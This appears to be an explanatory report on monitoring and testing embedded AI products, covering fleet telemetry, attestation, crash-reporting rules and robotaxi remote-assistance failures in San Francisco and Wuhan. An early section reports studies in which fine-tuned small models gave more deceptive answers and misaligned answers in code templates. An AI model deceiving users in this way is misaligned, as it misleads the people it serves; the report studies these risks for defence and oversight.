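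The people affected by a product can also want different things. The owner of a doorbell camera wants to know who is at the door, the manufacturer may want the footage to improve its models, and a neighbour walking past has agreed to neither use. A camera can do exactly what its owner wants and still wrong the neighbour, and no test of refusals would detect this. Designers have to settle such conflicts when they decide what the camera recognises, how long it keeps the footage and where it sends it.

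### Can a model this small deceive or plan?

In tests by Domingues and colleagues, deceptive answers became more common in every model after fine-tuning, though only very slightly in Qwen3.8-27B. The average shift was 0.58 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.41 in Qwen3 8B, two models small enough for some consumer devices. The shift measures the increase in deceptive answers as a share of the largest increase possible. Before fine-tuning, the models already gave deceptive answers to 46 to 70 per cent of these prompts, so Gemma's shift means an increase of roughly 17 to 32 percentage points. Some of the apparent deception may be plain error, because Gemma also lost almost 6 points of general ability and the judges scored deception against reference answers.

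Long-range planning is much less plausible at present. The deception test scored answers to prompts, and a model can give a false answer without any longer plan. Phone-sized models rarely finish long tasks, and Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and without a goal. A manufacturer has reason to worry that a small model will mislead a user in a single conversation, but little reason yet to worry that it will pursue a hidden aim for weeks.

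That judgement could become outdated within the life of a product, because small models are improving quickly and a car may stay on the road for fifteen years. A hybrid product can already pass a request to a frontier model, and then the size of the model on the device is a poor guide to how well the whole system can plan.

### How far a narrow function limits harm

Manufacturers can reply that a product with one job can do only limited damage. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Small Language Models Create New Security Risks*, Satish Ganesan of the chip company Synaptics describes language models for robot arms with perhaps 70 million parameters, trained on very specific tasks. The reply is a good one for a model like that, because it probably can't give medical advice and its main danger is that it moves the arm wrongly.

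Restrictions outside the model help with larger models too. If ordinary code enforces the Mercedes-Benz team's limits on cabin temperature and seat heating, a tester can try all 25 permitted whole-degree temperatures and all four heating levels. A designer can also narrow the inputs, for example by offering a menu, though this gives up the free conversation that made a language model attractive.

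Permissions matter most when a model can act. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises operators to give an AI agent access only to the systems, data and commands it needs. Where AI controls equipment, they should work out the worst a failure could do and add independent safeguards where none exist, such as spring-return valves, which return to a safe position on their own. These valves work equally well whether the failure comes from a bug, a bad fine-tune or an intruder.

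None of this removes abilities from the model itself, such as the Cerence assistant's knowledge of films. A product that answers in free text or speech can give advice on anything the model knows about, however few buttons it has. A model used only to summarise documents is still open to prompt injection.

A model that seems safe in conversation may also misbehave when it has to reply in a fixed format. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in a Python template, which resembled the training data. This was true even of models that had seemed fine when they answered ordinary questions. Because embedded models often reply in fixed formats that other software can read, manufacturers need to test them in those formats as well as in conversation.

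### Testing hundreds of variants at a reasonable cost

Most manufacturers can't run a full safety evaluation on every variant. The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues has 3,202 items and collects ten answers to each open-ended prompt, so testing 600 configurations could require as many as 19 million answers. It takes less work to run a short test on every variant and save the long one for those that look suspicious.

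The short test can be a regression suite, a fixed set of inputs that engineers rerun after every change to compare the new answers with the old. Rane built one from the 200 inputs on which the original model was closest to giving a different answer, chosen before any conversion. In each of the 46 conversions that altered 0.5 per cent or more of decisions, at least one of the 200 answers changed. None changed in the 35 exact conversions. Two hundred inputs picked at random missed some of the faulty conversions. Testing 600 configurations this way takes 120,000 runs, which is a modest amount of computation for a small classifier.

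Kadadekar offers a similar shortcut for chat models, a screen based on how refusals are worded. Models that were starting to refuse less often also tended to lose their standard opening phrases. The screen flagged all ten of the worst or nearly worst cases for full testing and put 23 of the 45 compressed variants in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar tuned it on the same models, so a manufacturer would have to recalibrate it for its own models.

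Engineers also have to decide how many changed answers are too many. Kaya found that 8-bit copies worded most replies differently, and that the judged outcome changed for 3 to 10 per cent of prompts in a test where the overall rate of harmful answers hardly changed. A few changed answers may not matter in a chatbot, but in a car even one matters if the command was to open a window and the model now opens the boot.

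When even the short test is too expensive to run on every variant, a manufacturer can test a sample of configurations. Software testers often choose a sample in which every pair of options appears together at least once. In the example of 600 configurations, 50 are enough, because ten fine-tunes and five sets of instructions combine in 50 ways, and the base versions and precisions can be spread across them. This sample would catch a fine-tune that fails only at 4 bits, but it could miss a fault that needs three particular options at once. A random sample of 50 is weaker. If six of the 600 configurations were faulty, it would miss all six about 59 per cent of the time.

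The number of prompts also limits how small a change a test can detect. With 400 prompts, Kaya could measure Llama's 10-point change to within about 4 points either way. Abbas and colleagues found an average change of 2.6 points, and it would take roughly 900 prompts to distinguish a change that small from chance in a single model. If a manufacturer tries 50 harmful requests and sees no difference, it has ruled out only a large change.

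Whatever the sample, the last test should use the build that ships, with its final instructions and filters, on the hardware customers will own. Two of the converter faults Rane found appeared only when the device software tried to load the finished file. Abbas and colleagues found that some 8-bit models gave different answers depending on which other questions the computer was processing at the same time. A model may therefore behave differently in a laboratory that handles questions in batches than in a kitchen, where it answers one person at a time.

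For a hybrid product, the test also has to include the model on the server. The provider may replace that model at any time, so the manufacturer needs to rerun the suite on a schedule as well as before its own updates.

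## How can anyone tell what a fleet of devices is doing?

A fleet is all the devices or installations that one operator or manufacturer can address together. The provider of a hosted model can check its own logs, but a manufacturer with a million devices in people's homes depends on what the devices send back and what customers report. It can't interpret either without knowing which model each device is running.

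### Which products contain which model?

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to begin with an inventory of every system that uses AI, including features that people don't usually think of as AI. For each system, they should record what it does, what a failure could cause, whether it controls anything physical, whether a person can take over and how much it depends on a server. A supplier can add an AI feature in an ordinary update, so the inventory goes out of date unless someone reviews it with every change.

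Software engineers already keep a similar list, the software bill of materials, which records the components in a piece of software. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote in 2023 that AI models belong on it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has since agreed on what an AI version should contain. Each model's entry gives its name, version, producer, licence, hash and lineage (the earlier models it descends from).

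A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. If a single parameter changes, so does the hash, so it identifies one exact variant but can't identify related models. The Mercedes-Benz team's model is derived from Phi-3 mini, but the two hashes have nothing in common. If someone discovers a flaw in Phi-3 mini, only the lineage entry connects that flaw to the car. The producer writes that entry, and nobody can check it by computing a hash.

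Models inside purchased business software are harder to trace. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) tells buyers to ask for a list of the software's components, and it covers AI software and software that runs on the supplier's servers. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also wants the list to show which outside services receive data. With that information, a customer could see that a button for summarising documents sends the documents to a third company.

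But the G7 elements are voluntary, and where a producer gives no version number, the entry reads "unknown". A supplier can also switch the model on its server the day after the customer receives the list. And no supplier's list covers employees who use AI services through their own accounts. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, heard this complaint at workshops held by NIST, the US standards agency. The study draws on the views of about 200 outside experts and the findings of 87 papers, so it is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of how often monitoring fails.

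### What a device sends back

The table shows what a hypothetical door lock might report at the end of a day. The lock opens when its camera recognises a member of the household. A small model on the lock makes about 20 decisions a day and passes uncertain matches to a larger model on a server. The numbers are invented, but most of the fields come from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

| Field | Today's value | What an unusual value could mean |
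|---|---|---|
| Firmware hash | Matches version 4.2 | Missed update or altered software |
| Model hash | Matches the approved model | Wrong variant or tampering |
| Attestation | Passed at 03:10 | The lock can't prove what it is running |
| Inference count | 20, of which 2 went to the server | Someone is trying the lock repeatedly |
| Confidence | Median 0.97, lowest 0.71 | Unfamiliar faces or poor light |
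| Latency | Median 180 milliseconds | Overloaded chip or slow server |
| Overrides | 1 (a resident used a key after a refusal) | The model is refusing the wrong people |
| Sensor health | Camera normal | Dirty or damaged lens |
| Connection | Offline for 40 minutes | Network fault or interference |

Confidence is a score that the model produces about its own answer, so a high value is no guarantee that the answer was right.

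The Centre wants a failed integrity check to trigger an immediate alarm, while staff can look at milder anomalies later, since people who receive too many alarms stop reading them. It also wants devices to sign their records and to store them while offline. A manufacturer should still worry about locks that send no records for weeks, because broken or stolen locks are more likely than others to stop reporting.

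A hybrid product splits its records between the device and a server. To reconstruct one decision by a lock that relies on a server to recognise faces, an engineer has to match the lock's record with the server's log. Rao and colleagues at NIST list logs scattered across different machines as a common obstacle. Unless both records carry the same request number, the engineer may see that the server recognised a face but not whether the lock then opened.

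### What attestation proves

A lock that has been tampered with could simply send the hash that the manufacturer expects. Attestation makes this lie much harder to tell, because the device has to back up its report with a cryptographic signature. A typical design works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a protected part of the lock's chip and records the matching public key.
2. When the lock starts, each piece of software computes the hash of the next piece before running it. The chip keeps these hashes in a register that software can add to but not rewrite.
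3. The lock does the same with the model file when it loads the model.
4. The manufacturer's server sends the lock a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with its secret key.
6. The server checks the signature with the public key and compares the hashes with its list of approved versions. The random number shows that the answer is fresh and not a recording of an earlier one.

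For systems that need more protection, the Centre suggests giving a device its network credentials only after it passes the check. A lock with unapproved software would then lose access to the server, though its local model might keep opening the door.

Passing an attestation check shows that a chip with the right key recorded the approved files when they loaded. It doesn't show that the software stayed unchanged in memory afterwards. In a hybrid product, the check also doesn't cover the model on the server unless the provider attests to that model separately.

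Attestation can show that a device is running the model its manufacturer approved, but not that the model behaves well. If the manufacturer approves a model that opens the door to strangers in woolly hats, every lock in the fleet will pass attestation with that fault. An approved copy of one of Rane's altered classifiers would pass too. Only testing can show whether the manufacturer should have approved a model.

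Physical access weakens even the narrower guarantee. A thief can unscrew a lock and work on it for weeks. Manufacturers often isolate a model in software or in a protected area of the processor, but *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 works, reports that many studies have found ways around such isolation. Known attacks on small chips include reading out their memory, inferring secrets from physical signals such as power use, and disturbing the chip so that it makes errors the attacker can exploit. Very small chips can't run some of the strongest defences, although many can still block unsigned software from starting.

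An attacker who extracts the secret key can run any model and still sign the approved hashes. This compromises only one lock if each lock has its own key, but the whole fleet if the manufacturer used the same key everywhere.

Some attacks leave the device's software untouched. The Centre warns that a pattern placed in front of a camera can mislead a vision model without any digital intrusion, and a lock fooled this way would still pass attestation. Roughly a third of the attack papers in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* concern adversarial inputs like these, yet the review found no defence paper devoted to them. Half of the defence papers deal with theft of intellectual property, which suggests that the field has worked hardest to prevent losses to model owners.

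### Finding a rare failure

Suppose the manufacturer has sold a million locks, each making 20 decisions a day, and the model opens the door to a stranger once in 10 million decisions. The fleet makes 20 million decisions a day, so there are two such failures a day.

To save bandwidth, each lock reports a random 1 per cent of its decisions. The manufacturer then receives reports of 0.02 failures a day, and the first arrives after 50 days on average. By then about 100 doors have opened to strangers. The chance of having received at least one report of a failure after t days is 1 − e^(−0.02t), which reaches 95 per cent at about 150 days, or 300 failures. A single report may look like a fluke, and a 95 per cent chance of having at least two takes almost 240 days.

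This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that someone recognises the failure when it appears in the sample. The sample contains 200,000 decisions a day. If each takes ten seconds to review, the manufacturer would need about 70 full-time reviewers to look at them all.

An individual owner is far less able than the manufacturer to identify the fault. One lock would take about 1,370 years to make 10 million decisions, so hardly any owner will ever experience the fault, and one who does has no other cases to compare it with. The manufacturer can compare ten cases and notice that all of them happened in low evening sun on locks with the same model hash.

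Data from a fleet can also reveal small differences that affect many people. If the lock refuses older residents 3 per cent of the time and younger ones 1 per cent, an older resident who is shut out will probably blame the light. Researchers cited by Rao and colleagues at NIST point out that a harm spread across thousands of people may be invisible to each of them. To detect the difference between age groups, the manufacturer would need to know its customers' ages, which a careful manufacturer may have chosen not to collect.

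As an alternative to random sampling, the lock could report every low-confidence decision and every override. This would catch many wrongful refusals, because residents who are locked out override the lock with a key. It would miss most wrongful openings, because the model is usually confident when it makes them and a stranger who has been let in has no reason to override the decision.

Even full logging doesn't reveal such silent failures. The manufacturer would have all 20 million decisions, including both failures, but the entry for a stranger would look just like the entry for a daughter coming home from school. The log lacks ground truth, a reliable record of who was actually at the door. Rao and colleagues report that for deployed AI this record is often late, expensive or unavailable. The manufacturer has to get it from another source, for instance by comparing the lock's decisions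 with burglary reports or having a stronger model on the server check a sample of the images.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a change in a model's inputs or performance after release. For example, a face-recognition lock might start refusing residents it recognised in summer when they begin wearing scarves in November. Engineers look for drift by recording a baseline, such as the usual share of refusals, and raising an alarm when new figures differ too much from it.

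A large fleet makes it quick to detect a change in behaviour. It takes roughly 4,000 decisions to detect fairly reliably that refusals have risen from 5 to 6 per cent of decisions. A million locks together make that many in less than half a minute, while a single lock takes 200 days.

An average over the whole fleet can still hide a serious fault in a small part of it. If a bad batch of lenses raises the refusal rate from 5 to 15 per cent on 1 per cent of the locks, the fleet's average rises only to 5.1 per cent, and staff would probably ignore it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security therefore recommends a separate baseline for each class of device. Here the class would have to be narrower than a single model of lock, since a baseline for the whole model would still mix the bad lenses with the good ones.

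An alarm doesn't identify the cause. The Centre says it could be a sensor fault, hostile interference or a deteriorating model, and in a hybrid product the provider may also have replaced the model on the server. Monitoring for drift also misses faults that have been there since launch, such as the lock that opens to strangers in woolly hats, because they are part of the baseline. Experts at the NIST workshops were still asking how to set baselines and thresholds, so manufacturers don't yet have an established standard to follow.

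### What privacy protection hides from an investigator

Every record that leaves a device weakens the privacy that local processing is meant to provide. Removing names is not enough because, as Rao and colleagues note, a third party may be able to identify people from timestamps and details of activity. A log of when a lock opened, for example, shows when the house is usually empty.

Federated analytics reduces this exposure. The manufacturer sends a question to the locks, each lock computes its own answer, and the server combines the answers into a total. If the locks also use secure aggregation, they encrypt their answers so that the server can read only the sum. The manufacturer might then learn that the locks refused a million faces yesterday, without receiving any images or learning how many refusals came from any one house.

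A total can still reveal one household's data, especially in a small group. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise, so that one household's data can change the probability of any published result by at most a fixed factor. In the simplest version, each lock tosses a virtual coin before it reports whether its camera had a fault that day. If the coin lands heads, the lock reports the true answer, and if it lands tails, the lock tosses again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. The probability of a "yes" is three in four if the camera had a fault and one in four if it didn't, so the factor is three, and a single report can't prove whether a household's camera had a fault.

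The manufacturer can subtract the expected number of false answers and estimate the true total. For a million locks, the estimate will usually be within 1,700 of the truth. That is accurate enough to clearly show an increase in faulty cameras from 50,000 to 60,000, but not to detect a rare and dangerous fault in two locks.

A better design adds the noise once, to the combined total, instead of in every lock. This gives the same protection with an error of only one or two locks, but someone has to make sure the server never sees the separate answers. The protection also weakens if the manufacturer asks the same question every day without adding more noise.

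An investigator can't learn from either design which lock failed or whose face was in front of it. Separate totals for each model hash can narrow a fault down to one build, but noise distorts a build's total more when only a few locks run it. The developers of Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude, call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", as cited by Rao and colleagues.

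One compromise is for the lock to keep detailed records for a few weeks and release them only with the owner's permission, while the manufacturer monitors the totals. This works well when an owner has noticed a break-in, but it does little for silent failures, because an owner who has noticed nothing has no reason to release the records before the lock deletes them.

### Incident reports and investigations

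Telemetry can miss a failure that a person noticed, so manufacturers also need complaints. Complaints are a biased sample. An expert at the NIST workshops observed that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and many users don't know that they can report a problem. Public databases of AI incidents use different criteria, so their counts are hard to compare.

Once engineers have a useful report of a failure, they identify the exact build, recover the camera input, run it again and search the fleet for similar cases. If the failure doesn't recur, they have to consider what was different at the time of the failure, such as the temperature of the chip or the version of the model on the server. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises operators to keep tamper-resistant logs of what the AI did and when people intervened, including near misses.

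The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, requires some crash reports for driving automation. It first issued its crash-reporting order in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers both automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed at the same time but require the driver to stay engaged throughout.

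A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. The deadline depends on the outcome:

| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or someone taken to hospital | 5 days | 5 days |
| Air bag deployed | 5 days | 5 days |
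| Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Near miss | No report | No report |

The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, even a newspaper article or an unverified complaint. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation. The order applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Private owners don't have to report.

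NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 alleged crashes with automated driving systems and 787 with Level 2 systems between June and the end of 2025. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up with companies under the order had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls. Before 2021, the agency learned of such crashes haphazardly, often from the press.

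You can't tell from these counts which system is safer, because companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drove. A company with 100 crashes may have the lowest crash rate in the industry if its cars covered enough miles. In 2026, several commenters on the order asked for more information, including mileage, near misses and independent checks. NHTSA refused all three, mainly because they would mean more work for companies and verification would cause delays. It says the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare technologies, and it can still demand mileage once it investigates. That is a fair defence if the aim is to find defects, but near-miss reports could warn the agency before anyone is hurt, and an automated car's sensors may well have recorded the near misses already.

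The order also depends on what companies know. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically transmit a record of each crash will hear about more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so it may look worse. Some companies have also misunderstood either their own systems or the reporting form. NHTSA acknowledges on its data page that, under earlier versions of the order, companies reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa.

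Outside researchers get less information than the regulator. NHTSA publishes the reports but lets companies ask to keep three items confidential: the automation version, the written account of the crash, and whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work). Without the version, a researcher can't tell whether different crashes involved the same model.

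The agency is drafting a regulation to replace the temporary order. In June 2026 the United States also voted for a United Nations technical regulation on automated driving. The draft that NHTSA put out for comment in January included requirements for monitoring vehicles after deployment.

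## What happens when many devices need human help at once?

Telemetry and crash reports usually reach a manufacturer after something has gone wrong. Some operators also keep people on duty to help devices during operation. In this arrangement, called supervision by exception, a device acts alone and sends a request to a person when its software can't decide what to do. One person can look after many devices if few of them need help at the same time.

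Robotaxis are the best-documented case, partly because anyone in the street can film one that has stopped.

### One assistant for 43 cars

NHTSA distinguishes several forms of remote assistance: confirming an action the car has proposed, giving guidance, permitting the car to depart from a programmed rule, and driving it from a distance. The robotaxi company Waymo says its assistants don't drive. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, they don't watch the cars continuously either. They answer specific requests, and the car's software can use or reject the advice. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars.

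Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help. Edward Markey, a US senator, put this question to seven companies in February 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to answer it, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which draws on their replies from February and March. Among its other findings:

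- Only Waymo uses assistants overseas. They make up half of its assistants and need a local driving licence, not an American one.
- Tesla's assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.
- The average one-way delay in communication ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.
- Every company said that its software would ignore dangerous advice.

A car stopped at a junction can wait many minutes for advice if every human assistant is busy, and the inquiry produced no figures for that wait. The senator's staff treat much shorter delays in receiving advice as a serious risk. Such delays would be serious for someone steering a car remotely, but a stopped car loses little if advice arrives a tenth of a second later.

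US crash investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after an assistant gave the car incorrect information, which casts doubt on the companies' assurance about bad advice. This is one case, but it suggests a general weakness, because a car that asks for help when its software can't settle a question is poorly equipped to recognise a wrong answer.

No federal standard sets a minimum number of remote assistants for autonomous vehicles or a maximum wait for their help. Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

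### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software also sends a human assistant a request to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits for the reply.

The most detailed timeline comes from Waymo's (2026) answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo said that some traffic lights were out by noon but that its cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal. Replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

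Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each, totalling at least 53 hours. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, appears to confuse stops with cars when it writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

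The consequences were still serious. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road.

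Waymo's public explanation is that it had not adapted its precautions as the service grew. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations when the service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. It can now mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there cross dark junctions with fewer requests. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests.

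Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and said that it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake. He said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that companies can handle one.

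Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety issue that needed new rules. Koopman has the stronger argument, at least on timing. By Waymo's account, almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension, and the new alert is meant to shorten that delay.

The fleet-wide change also removes a human check from crossings where the software would previously have requested one. If the new instruction is wrong for a certain kind of junction, every car in the region may make the same mistake there, with no assistant to notice it.

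It also addresses only blackouts. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

### Why staffing for an average day fails

A simple queue shows how suddenly such a system can fail. The request figures here are assumptions, since the companies won't disclose the real ones. Suppose 3,000 cars share 70 assistants and each request takes 30 seconds. The assistants can then handle 140 requests a minute.

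If each car needs help once an hour, 50 requests arrive every minute and keep about 25 assistants busy. If the cars' problems are unrelated, the number of busy assistants will nearly always stay between 10 and 40. A staff of 70 therefore seems generous, and almost no request has to wait.

Now suppose a blackout makes each car request help every 15 minutes. That is 200 requests a minute, 60 more than the assistants can clear. After ten minutes, 600 cars (60 × 10) are waiting, a fifth of the fleet. A new request then has to wait more than four minutes (600 ÷ 140).

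| Requests per minute | Assistants needed to keep up | Cars waiting after 10 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 0 | None |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | Almost none |
| 200 | 100 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
| 300 | 150 | 1,600 | 11.4 minutes |

Passengers notice nothing when demand doubles from 50 to 100 requests a minute, but if it doubles again to 200, the streets fill with stationary cars. A manager who looks only at average waiting times would therefore see little warning. The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If demand falls back to 50 a minute after ten minutes at 200, the assistants need almost seven more minutes to clear the backlog.

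The example leaves out two effects. A waiting car sends no further requests, so a long queue would grow more slowly than the table shows. But requests may take longer than usual in a blackout, which would make the queue grow faster. If each took a minute, 70 assistants could handle only 70 requests a minute, so even 100 requests a minute would be too many.

Staffing for the average works only while the cars' problems are independent. A blackout, a storm or a faulty update gives many cars the same problem at once, so sharing assistants across a large fleet offers no protection. The operator could employ 100 assistants, but at least 30 would have nothing to do on most days. It could also train other staff to help in emergencies, or take cars out of service as soon as the queue begins to grow. The cheapest remedy is often to send one answer to all the affected cars. If 150 of the 200 requests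 concern dark traffic lights, a single instruction to the fleet brings demand back to 50.

The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, observed that some of the stationary robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may free a car that is still blocked by another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that systems for sorting and assigning requests may be inadequate across the industry, making delays grow even faster than a shortage of assistants would explain. Waymo has since told the city that it is creating a system to prioritize problems.

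### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. The police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and said nobody was hurt, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), though videos showed other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours (Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026)).

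Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. He told the reporter that customer service did not answer his repeated calls. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car cited a "network issue".

The official cause is a "system failure", and neither Baidu nor the government had published any details as of late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a programmed stop. It cites no official finding, so this explanation is plausible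 but unconfirmed.

If it is correct, the cars in Wuhan may have been unable to reach anyone, in which case extra assistants would not have helped. In San Francisco, by contrast, requests got through but too few people were free to answer them. A car that drives itself but stops when it loses its server is a hybrid product, and its operator has to plan for both lost connections and too few assistants.

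Fortune (2026) reported that China stopped issuing new permits in April, which kept companies from enlarging their fleets, starting new tests or expanding to more cities. An industry-wide safety review ended in late June, and by late July some cities had gradually begun to issue permits again. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Apollo Go was taking bookings in three districts of Wuhan by August 3, about four months after it suspended service there, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

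### Stopping is safe for one car

A device enters a fallback state when its model can't be trusted or can't get help. Engineers who work on automated driving call the car's version a minimal risk condition. Several companies told Markey that their cars are often designed to reach one, typically by pulling over, when they can't contact an assistant in time. This assumes that the car can reach the roadside without help.

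Other drivers can usually go round one car that stops in its lane, but a hundred stopped cars may block one another, the tow trucks and the ambulances. Pulling over is better, but at six metres each, the 829 cars in San Francisco's blackout would have needed about five kilometres of free kerb. An operator therefore needs to test a fallback state with the whole fleet in it at once, since a test with one car would miss the problem.

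Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard that merely stopping in traffic does not meet. He thinks a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as Level 3 automation, which relies on a driver to take over, rather than Level 4, which must operate without that help.

China has moved towards such a floor. A mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, due to take effect on July 1, 2027, regulates when and how a car must enter its fallback state. Ji Xuehong of North China University of Technology explains in 经济参考报's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026) that a car has to pull over instead of stopping in the road. The version submitted for approval in June also required cars to manage on their own when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 数智研究社. That requirement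 would cover both the San Francisco and Wuhan cases, if regulators test for it with many cars at once.

### Controls that work without the model or the network

When a device's fallback state causes the problem, someone nearby has to be able to intervene. California updated its rules for autonomous vehicles on April 28, 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Autonomous Vehicle International explains that emergency officials can order a fleet out of an area, which gives the company two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

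The hotline and the order to leave both need a working network, and the order also needs cars that can still drive themselves. In an outage like Wuhan's, the manual override may be the only one of the three that works. But Lurie wrote to the state in July that, according to reports, overrides on Waymo cars "did not work as designed" during the gridlock on July 4 (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)). Although second-hand, this evidence is a good reason to test the override on real cars before an emergency.

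The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises that a shutdown control should not rely on the AI's cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to the network. A button that stops a car by sending a message through a server won't work when the server is down, so a local control has to act directly on the machinery. In a car, it also has to do more than cut the power, because a car with locked wheels is still an obstacle. The control has to let a firefighter release the brakes and push the car aside.

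Local controls have drawbacks too. A thief or prankster may misuse a switch that any firefighter can use, but locking it may keep out the person who needs it most. Manual controls also shift work onto public services. San Francisco officials told Waymo that moving its cars was not the city's job, and the company's representatives acknowledged the point. An operator that relies on people at the scene should provide enough staff of its own.

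### Appliances and business software

Most embedded models do nothing as dangerous as driving, but many of their makers also rely on a small support team and a server. When many devices enter the same fallback state at once, the harm depends on the product, as these hypothetical examples show.

| Product | Fallback state | Effect if thousands enter it together |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Stops in its lane | Blocked streets and delayed ambulances |
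| Door lock with face recognition | Stays shut but accepts a key | Residents without keys overwhelm the support line |
| Refrigerator with food recognition | Keeps cooling but stops identifying food | Very little |
| Invoice software | Holds doubtful invoices for a clerk | A backlog and late payments |

The refrigerator is a good design to copy because its essential function, cooling, doesn't depend on the AI. If the AI fails, the owner can wait days for a repair. Manufacturers can often design other products the same way. A heating system can go back to an ordinary thermostat, and a lock can keep a mechanical keyhole.

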